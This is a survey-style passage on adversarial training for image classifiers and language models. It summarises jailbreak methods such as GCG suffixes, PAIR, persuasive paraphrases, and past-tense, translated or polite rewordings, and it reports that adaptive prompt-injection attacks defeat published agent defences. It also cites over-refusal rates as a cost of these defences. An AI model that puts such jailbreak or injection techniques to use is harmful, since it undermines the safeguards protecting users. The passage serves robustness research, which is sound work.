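In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to cover every change to an image that people wouldn't notice, instead of listing kinds of attack. They measured the distance between images with LPIPS, which normalises the outputs of a neural network's layers, joins them into one vector φ(x) for each image, and takes the Euclidean distance between the vectors. Perceptual adversarial training uses the standard objective, with U(x) as the set of all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of x.

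In a test of the LPIPS distance against human judgement, people saw 2,800 pairs of images and gave about 14,000 answers on whether the two looked the same. Across attacks, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS when it was computed using AlexNet, an older image classifier. Pixel distances vary widely between kinds of attack that people notice equally often, so a single limit on pixel distance would have to be very large to cover them all.

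The perceptually trained network was not trained on any of the five attacks in the next table. Spatial attacks bend the image, and recolouring attacks change its colours consistently. The networks are ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet categories.

| Attack | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
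| ℓ2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five (union) | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual PGD | 1.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did slightly worse than ℓ2 training against pixel and JPEG attacks but much better against spatial and recolouring attacks. It raised union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, from 12.3% to 32.5%. On CIFAR10, a perceptually trained network reached 27.8% union accuracy against four attacks it hadn't been trained on, compared with 21.4% for a "max" scheme trained on all four. But it classified only 71.6% of clean images correctly. A second version, with clean accuracy of 82.4%, had a union accuracy of 21.9%, about the same as the "max" scheme.

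The last two rows of the table concern attacks limited by perceptual distance. Perceptual PGD has difficulty pulling an image back within the limit because the boundary depends on a neural network. The Lagrangian attack lets the image exceed the limit during the search but subtracts a penalty that grows with the excess distance. It adjusts the weight on this penalty until it finds a successful image within the limit. With the same limit for both attacks, accuracy was 29.2% under perceptual PGD and 2.4% under the Lagrangian attack. Almost all of the apparent robustness to this class therefore came from perceptual PGD failing to find successful images that existed within the limit.

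The five familiar attacks find only some of the images in the perceptual set, so a network can resist those attacks and still fail on other images in the set. Training used a faster version of the Lagrangian attack, which doesn't adjust the penalty and may have missed many of those failures. The set may also be too varied for the network to learn. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but a mismatch between the distances used in training and testing isn't the main cause, because accuracy under the Lagrangian attack was only 1.6% even when Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to measure distance in both.

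Perceptual training also helped less on a different set of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported that it raised average accuracy on unseen attacks by about 15 points. Kaufmann and colleagues found that on their suite, with 100 categories, it raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 26.2%, and to 29.5% when combined with a penalty on variation in the network's internal features.

### Why a larger ball doesn't solve the problem

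Enlarging the ball causes the same problem as in the certified MNIST model, whose ball contained pictures of other digits. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an invariance adversarial example if the network still gives the original answer. For each image, they define ε* as the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Suppose ε* is 0.35 for a handwritten 3, and thickening the pen stroke is a change of 0.9. A network trained on a ball of radius 0.3 may fail on the thicker 3, but one trained on a ball of radius 0.9 is trained to answer "3" for some images that are really 5s.

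The same conflict occurs whenever some harmless change is larger than ε*. In one example, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise.

Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST by searching the dataset for a digit of another class that was close to the original, after trying small rotations and shifts to line the two up. They then moved the original towards that digit within the limit. Networks that were more robust to changes within the ball disagreed with people more often on these images. Even networks that resisted only ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to them than undefended networks.

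The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust over such large perturbation balls. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, training fails at radii well below those at which true labels commonly change, so the conflict with true labels limits future progress more than it explains today's low scores. A union of smaller, differently shaped perturbation sets can avoid this conflict, but someone has to specify each set.

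Developers could add new kinds of attack to the training as they appear. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies this approach with an extra penalty in the training loss. Without the penalty, a network trained on the kaleidoscope attack had 84.9% accuracy under that attack but averaged 34.6% over twelve kinds of attack, and it classified no image correctly under all twelve. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the average rose to 43.3%, and the network classified 6.0% of images correctly under all twelve. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 72.0% on unattacked images and from 84.9% to 65.0% under the kaleidoscope attack.

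The effect on clean accuracy depended on the attack. For networks trained on the glitch attack, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 didn't reduce clean accuracy, and average accuracy over the twelve kinds rose from 46.3% to 50.7%, but union accuracy was still only 2.8%. Continual training also leaves the model exposed to each new attack until somebody discovers it and retrains the model.

### How many images does a network call a cat?

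Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, not just perturbations of existing images. They call this set a perceptual manifold. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough.

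They then measured how widely the samples spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because one direction dominates. Natural CIFAR10 images of a single class have a ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robustness, the images it confidently assigned to each class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, showed a similar gap, and its ratio was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

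They propose this as an explanation for adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls "cat" fill almost the whole space, then every picture of a dog is close to one of them. In a simplified model that replaces the real sets with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose. The distance shrinks as the argument predicts, but not by enough to account for adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas an attacker who changes every CIFAR10 value by 8/255 moves the image by 1.7.

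Across 18 networks with different levels of robustness, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and their sets were further from other images. This is a correlation, so adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. The measurements also depend on the method. Samples that start as noise may keep much of the noise's spread, and the 90% confidence threshold is stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident about the test images they classify correctly.

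Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the set of natural images, and they were confident about many images that people wouldn't recognise. Samples from these sets began to resemble the right object only for the few classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions.

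## Which attacks has adversarial training of language models been shown to resist?

Adversarial training has made language models much harder to break with the attacks used in training and with several others. But no published result defines a class of prompts that a trained model resists, and ordinary rewordings of a request still get past many of these models.

Part of the reason is that the problem is less well defined. Prompts have no equivalent of the ball around a photograph discussed earlier. Rando and colleagues also point out that a chatbot has no single task. Researchers therefore can't use accuracy on one test set to check that a defence has left the model useful. They need some check of this kind because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request.

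Measuring attack success is also harder. Many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence can also score perfectly by using the evaluator's judge as a filter, since it blocks every answer the judge would mark as harmful but still lets through harmful answers the judge misses.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be an easier problem than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. This makes the goal easier to state, but it doesn't make it easier to find the prompts that produce those outputs. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrower problems with formal definitions. Adversarial training methods for language models do this in effect, since each searches a set of attacks that an algorithm can handle and depends on the resulting robustness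 extending beyond that set.

### What each method searches

Most of these methods use a version of an objective that Mantas Mazeika and co-authors proposed in 2024 along with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. For each harmful request x, the training data contain a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y. The search looks for the change δ that makes ŷ most likely, and training then minimises

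$$\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. This makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. A further term rewards good answers to ordinary requests, since without it the model may learn to refuse everything. The objective concerns one written harmful answer per request, so even a perfect search would leave out other harmful answers to the same request.

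The methods differ mainly in what δ can be. In R2D2, the method of Mazeika and co-authors, δ is a string of tokens added to the end of the request. R2D2 searches for this suffix with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens and then tests them. The set of possible suffixes is well defined but enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 suffixes of length 20, and GCG tests a few hundred candidates per step.

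Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided this discrete search by directly changing each token's embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model first converts the token. Each embedding may move anywhere within an ℓ2 ball, so a search much like PGD works as it does for pixels. One attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Their basic method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). A variant called CAPO keeps the model useful by comparing it with its original version, so it needs no separate data on ordinary requests.

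Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's hidden states, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, the attacker changes g(f(x)) into g(f(x) + δ). Casper, Schulze and colleagues used this method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They hoped that a failure which is hard to trigger with any input would be easier to trigger through the hidden states, where the network represents more abstract features. They chose perturbations only to raise the loss. Abhay Sheshadri and co-authors developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this version directs the perturbations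 at particular harmful behaviours.

*MixAT* (2025), by Csaba Dékány and co-authors, combines changes to the text with changes to its embeddings. Another language model rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and a search then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. The training attacks therefore lie within small balls in embedding space, each centred on a different paraphrase. Half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests.

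### Why a ball of embeddings is not a class of prompts

An attacker could submit any point in a ball around a photograph, because each one is also an image. But almost no point in a ball around a prompt's embeddings is something a user could type, because only the embeddings of actual tokens correspond to text.

The ball also leaves out nearly all the prompts that users could type. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius to 0.05 times the average length of a token's embedding for Mistral-7B and Llama 2. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 28 times that radius apart. Similar words have closer embeddings, but the ball may still contain no token except the original. Every point in the ball has the same number of tokens as the original prompt, so the ball can't contain the prompt with a suffix added. Most translations and paraphrases are outside it too.

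Training on the ball can therefore help against real prompts only indirectly, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that it does help. Across versions of one small model, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG, although the p-value they report implies that they compared only about four models. The same fine-tuning without embedding attacks gave almost no robustness.

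Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that sees N worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last m examples themselves, each by up to ρ. The robust risk is then at most

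$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+m\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If these values stay the same, a larger ε lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings gives some protection against changes to inputs. But the singular values come out of the same training and may change with ε, and the last term doesn't shrink at all. The attacks in the theorem are also numerical changes within a ball, so the result suggests why the method might work on text but doesn't cover any class of jailbreaks.

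### Relaxed adversarial training

Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had proposed a more ambitious use of unreal inputs, called relaxed adversarial training, in 2019. They were concerned with failures that a developer can't trigger because nobody can construct the right input. In their proposal, the adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably. Training then penalises the model for how it would behave if the description were true.

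Any real input that causes a failure fits some description, so a model that behaved acceptably under every description would also be safe on every real input. However, some descriptions fit no possible input, so training may target situations that can't occur. Someone also has to judge how the model would behave in situations they can't show it.

Latent adversarial training resembles this proposal but uses a perturbed hidden state instead of the description. Casper and colleagues note that some hidden states can't result from any real input, and they think this is why the method could cover failures that developers haven't found. They don't expect real attackers to have access to hidden states. The guarantee would apply to latent adversarial training only if the search covered every hidden state that a harmful prompt can produce. Searching a ball around the states of known prompts doesn't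 ensure this, and a ball large enough to ensure it would probably include states that the model needs for ordinary requests.

### Results on attacks outside the training

*MixAT* compares the methods on the language model Zephyr-7B. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. PAP rewrites a request persuasively, and PAIR uses another language model to revise the prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers. In the "any" column, a request counts as broken if asking directly or using any of six attacks succeeded. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered in a test for excessive refusals.

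| Training | GCG suffixes | PAP | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Any | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Hidden states (better of two versions) | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
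| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

As with image classifiers, adversarial training protects best against the attack used in training. R2D2 stopped every suffix but failed against 65% of persuasive rewrites. Training on paraphrases stopped nearly all the persuasive rewrites but failed against 55% of suffixes. Some robustness did carry over, as MixAT resisted both PAIR and the human-written jailbreaks without being trained on either. But PAIR's rewrites resemble the paraphrases used in MixAT's training, and its main weakness was still suffixes, which are unlike those paraphrases.

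Robustness also depends on how the sets are combined. Alternating between plain paraphrases and perturbed originals left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 15% when the search perturbed the paraphrases. The training examples also need to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and co-authors generated them all in advance on the original model, the share of requests open to at least one attack roughly doubled on both models they tested.

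The result for training on hidden states may understate how well that method works. Dékány and co-authors had to train their own versions for Zephyr and found them difficult to tune. For Llama 3, a published model trained on hidden states had an "any" rate of 40%, while the version they trained with the same code had a rate of 67.5%.

With only 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even a measured rate of zero is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 7% on requests of the same kind. Differences in how researchers run an attack matter even more. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the same R2D2 model with PAIR and found a success rate of 60%, compared with 7.5% in the table. For their own version of Zephyr they found 10%, compared with 42.5%. R2D2 therefore resists PAIR better than Zephyr in the table but worse in their tests. A claim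 that a model is "robust to PAIR" is thus definite only if it specifies the attacking model, the number of attempts and the judge.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the same training can protect one model and not another. CAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr but only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B, although GCG's success rate fell sharply on both. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT left PAIR's rate at 40%, while CAPO reduced it to zero. When the researchers removed the limit on embedding attacks, the attacks broke every model, including the trained ones. Training had made harmful answers harder to reach from the original prompt, but the models could still give them.

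Casper and colleagues tested whether latent training, which perturbs a model's hidden states, protects against attacks of quite different kinds. On ImageNet, they used 18 of the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues had assembled. The models with the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness all came from latent training. Most of the networks they trained on ordinary ℓp attacks became less robust to these 18 attacks. When the task was to detect descriptions of injuries in text, latent training did better than training on embedding perturbations by only about 1%, measured by the area under the trade-off curve. They chose which layer to perturb by comparing robustness across layers, which may have favoured latent training. In language models with a hidden trigger, some settings of both latent and embedding training strengthened the trigger's effect.

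### Requests in other words

Adversarially trained models can fail even when the attacker uses no optimisation. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the requests in HarmBench are mostly commands, and that trained models had learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. It also refused some harmful requests phrased as commands but complied when they were phrased politely.

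They then rewrote the harmful requests politely. R2D2's model answered 12.5% of them, although GCG suffixes had not made it answer any. Mistral-7B trained with CAT answered 15%, down from 42.5% before training, and Zephyr trained on embeddings answered none, down from 52.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the automated judge marked several harmful answers as safe. On 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, R2D2's model answered only 42.5%, while the model trained on embeddings answered 99%.

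Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) cite two more failures of this kind in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Rewriting a request in the past tense or translating it into a language with little training data can get a model to answer it, and this may work even on a model that resists elaborate optimised attacks.

These prompts lie far outside the embedding ball, so a better search of it wouldn't help. The problem is the generalisation gap described earlier. Training finds bad points around a few hundred requests at most, and the attacker starts from a different sentence. New test images at least come from roughly the same distribution as the training set, but people can word a harmful request in far more ways than any such dataset contains.

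### Training on a distribution of prompts

Hu and colleagues try to close this gap by changing which prompts the search starts from. They divide harmful prompts into two kinds. Data-specific prompts, such as a plain request in unusual wording, would naturally precede a harmful answer in ordinary text. Different models learn from much the same text, so a data-specific prompt that works on one model tends to work on others. Model-specific prompts, such as most GCG suffixes, are very unlikely in natural text and exploit the quirks of one model.

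Existing datasets contain few prompts for each harmful behaviour, so Hu and colleagues generate more for distributional adversarial training (DAT). An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, but they need to generate a prompt from an answer. They use a diffusion language model, which can do this because it learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage.

1. Take a harmful answer from the HarmBench training data and hold it fixed.
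2. Have the diffusion model fill in the missing prompt 1,000 times.
3. Try these prompts on the model under training, have a judge score the answers, and keep the 16 prompts with the most harmful results.
4. Train on the selected prompts, 1,600 in all, with a search that perturbs their embeddings. A penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

The selection in the third step made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 best-scoring prompts, the model resisted 78% of attacks with new diffusion prompts, compared with 39% when they trained on the 16 worst-scoring ones. Variety also helped, as the share of these attacks resisted rose from 46% with one prompt per behaviour to 78% with 16.

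### What the bound covers

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let R_pop be the robust risk when prompts come from the true distribution of natural prompts for harmful answers, and R_diff the robust risk when they come from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

Here ε bounds how far the diffusion model is from the true distribution, and is not the radius of a ball. For one harmful answer, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. The theorem assumes that this distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε.

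For each harmful answer, both risks average the same loss, but over different distributions of prompts. Changing the distribution can change the average by at most the width of the loss's range, 2M, times the total variation distance between the distributions. Averaging over harmful answers proves the bound. If the loss is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the range has width 1, so the gap between the risks is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, an attack success rate of 2% on diffusion prompts would mean a rate of at most 7% on natural ones.

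The theorem therefore describes an average over natural prompts drawn at random, together with whatever perturbations the robust loss allows around each one. If one wording makes up a millionth of all natural prompts and always succeeds as an attack, it adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. The bound also shows only that the two risks are close, not that either is low.

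Nobody knows ε because the true distribution isn't available for comparison, and ε would be hard to estimate from samples of natural prompts. Suppose a certain harmful answer has 10^12 equally likely prompts. A perfect diffusion model would produce all of them equally often, giving ε = 0, while a poor one might produce only half of them, giving ε = 0.5. With a million natural prompts and a million from the diffusion model, the expected number of matching pairs would be one in both cases. Real prompts have structure that a cleverer test might use to show that ε is large, but proving that it is small would require ruling out every difference between the two distributions.

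The training also departs from the theorem in three ways. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 changes the distribution, and using a set of 1,600 prompts leaves a sampling error that the bound doesn't include. The harmful answers also come from one dataset, while the theorem averages over all harmful answers in natural text.

Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius so large that only the number of search steps, 20 or 40, limits the attack. Since unlimited embedding attacks broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested, the exact worst-case loss would probably be close to its maximum around every prompt. Both risks in the theorem would then be high, so the small gap between them wouldn't show that the model is robust. Training reduces only the loss that a short search finds, which the theorem doesn't cover.

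### How well distributional training worked

The tests used 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. "Best-of-N" uses 1,000 randomly garbled versions of each request, and "direct" repeats the original request 1,000 times. "Inpainting" uses 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. The table shows attack success rates, and the last column counts behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded.

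| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Hidden states (LAT) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
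| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

One new attack, inpainting, made earlier methods look much less robust. In the MixAT paper, the version of Llama 3 trained with MixAT and some GCG suffixes had an "any" rate of 15%. In this test, the first four attacks together succeeded on at most 10% of behaviours, but inpainting succeeded on 77%. The model would have seemed highly robust if only the first four had been tested.

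Hu and colleagues reduced the "any" rate to 36% on Llama 3 and 18% on Qwen. Almost all of this large improvement came from inpainting, which was a held-out attack only for the other methods, because DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. On the remaining four attacks, DAT did about as well as MixAT. The new prompts don't replace the embedding search, since Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of behaviours without it (the diffusion-only row).

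The tests didn't include past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests were part of the motivation. DAT may have fixed these failures if the diffusion model generates such prompts often enough, but the published results don't show whether it did. All the training methods also made Llama 3 refuse more harmless requests. It answered 66% of them originally and 46% after DAT, about the same as after CAT.

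### Other work from 2026

Two other methods from 2026 keep the existing searches and change the training around them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the requests on which the current attack does best. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss with roughly

$$\tau \log \Big(\tfrac1n \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

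where τ controls how strongly the largest losses dominate. For four requests with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets 95% of the weight when τ = 1 and about 48% when τ = 4. On Mistral-7B, this reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44% to 21%.

Mathematically, this is training against the worst distribution near the training data, but that distribution can only reweight requests already in the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that the method doesn't guarantee robustness to "substantially different unseen attacks". Some of the gains also came with many more refusals. On Zephyr, one version reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

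Fu and Wang added a term to CAT that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close together, as their theorem suggests. They tested ordinary CAT and their version on six models with six attacks. Ordinary CAT lowered the attack success rate in nearly every case. On Vicuna-7B, for example, GCG's rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% and PAIR's from 64.4% to 7.8%. But the models' answers got worse. A judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to a reference model's 91% of the time before CAT and only 16% of the time after it. Adding the new term raised this to 29% and left robustness similar, except against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 12.2% to 16.2%.

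All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Tests of the largest commercial models provide little evidence about adversarial training in particular, because a commercial system may combine several defences and its developer may change them without notice. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and the models also resisted attempts to reframe it. Most successes came from adaptive attacks that kept revising the prompt, and newer versions weren't always more robust.

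Smaller models have different weaknesses. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covered seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Disguised requests were the most successful kind of attack and worked at least sometimes on every model. Size didn't predict robustness, and the ranking of the models changed depending on how the evaluators measured success.

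## What does a failed attack prove about a defence?

A claim that a model resists a class of attacks covers every attack in the class, so one success within the class refutes it. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Another search may succeed, as when the inpainting attack in the last section broke a model that had seemed robust to four other attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, because an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there isn't one.

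A proof can limit how much a failed attack may have missed, as it does with certified defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network that a verifier had already proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The network kept 93.96% accuracy under their attacks.

### What random testing can show

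Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 attacks at random and they all fail. If each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3%. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

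The limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution. For example, the ten-coordinate classifier described earlier fails in one region of its ball. A uniformly random point in the ball lands in that region about 2 times in 10^18, so 1,000 random points would almost certainly all pass. The 0.3% limit would be correct for random points, but an attacker who had read the formula would still succeed on the first try.

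Even when the attacker does draw from the tested distribution, a low success rate may offer little protection. An attacker with a 0.1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 10,000 independent tries with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

An evaluator who ran 1,000 trials against the same model would see no successes 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 584,000 trials without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

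Real attempts may not be independent. If one request in a thousand always works and the others never do, an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request gains nothing by repeating it. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than 0.1% per attempt.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers have repeatedly mistaken failed attacks for robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed, without proof, that the defences were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on the gradient masking described earlier. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

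The designers of one ImageNet defence measured 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. They dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run that kind of attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

The two defences that didn't obscure their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network kept 47% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) of the pixel range, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its developers' claims. The other network kept only 15% accuracy against changes up to about half that size, but its developers had claimed little more.

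Adding adversarial training did not make a defence robust when the search used in training was weak. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The search used in training had worked poorly on the encoded pixels, so the network had never learned to resist a more effective one.

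Some checks can reveal that a search has gone wrong. For instance, an attack with no distance limit should always succeed against an image classifier, and random sampling shouldn't find errors that a gradient search misses. Athalye and colleagues note that such checks may not catch every faulty search, so a search that passes them can still have missed errors.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench now uses, so that results wouldn't depend on each evaluator's skill. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that searches at random without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For 48 of 49 published models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Robust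 accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Their results also show how much a single failed attack can mislead. One CIFAR10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under one version of PGD and 0.00% under the other. The versions try to maximise different quantities. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, has a gradient that almost vanishes when a model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant makes it more confident without changing its predictions, so its robustness as measured by PGD can rise even though the classifier is in effect the same.

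In 2017 almost no papers on defences tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one with existing techniques, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Surviving an adaptive attack by a defence's own designers is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail.

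Several of the original attacks optimised the wrong objective. Even a perfect search could have maximised that objective without producing a misclassified image, so the failure of these attacks showed nothing about the defences. Some designers also combined their defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because the search used in training was too weak.

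Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. AutoAttack does run without any tuning, but Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks can reject bad defences with little effort, but passing it is weaker evidence that a defence is good. RobustBench therefore lists each model's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

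### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, usually against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

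Seven of the twelve defences can be compared on AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents that use tools. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 80 scenarios. The "fixed" attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo, while the "adaptive" attack is an automated search that could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
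|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
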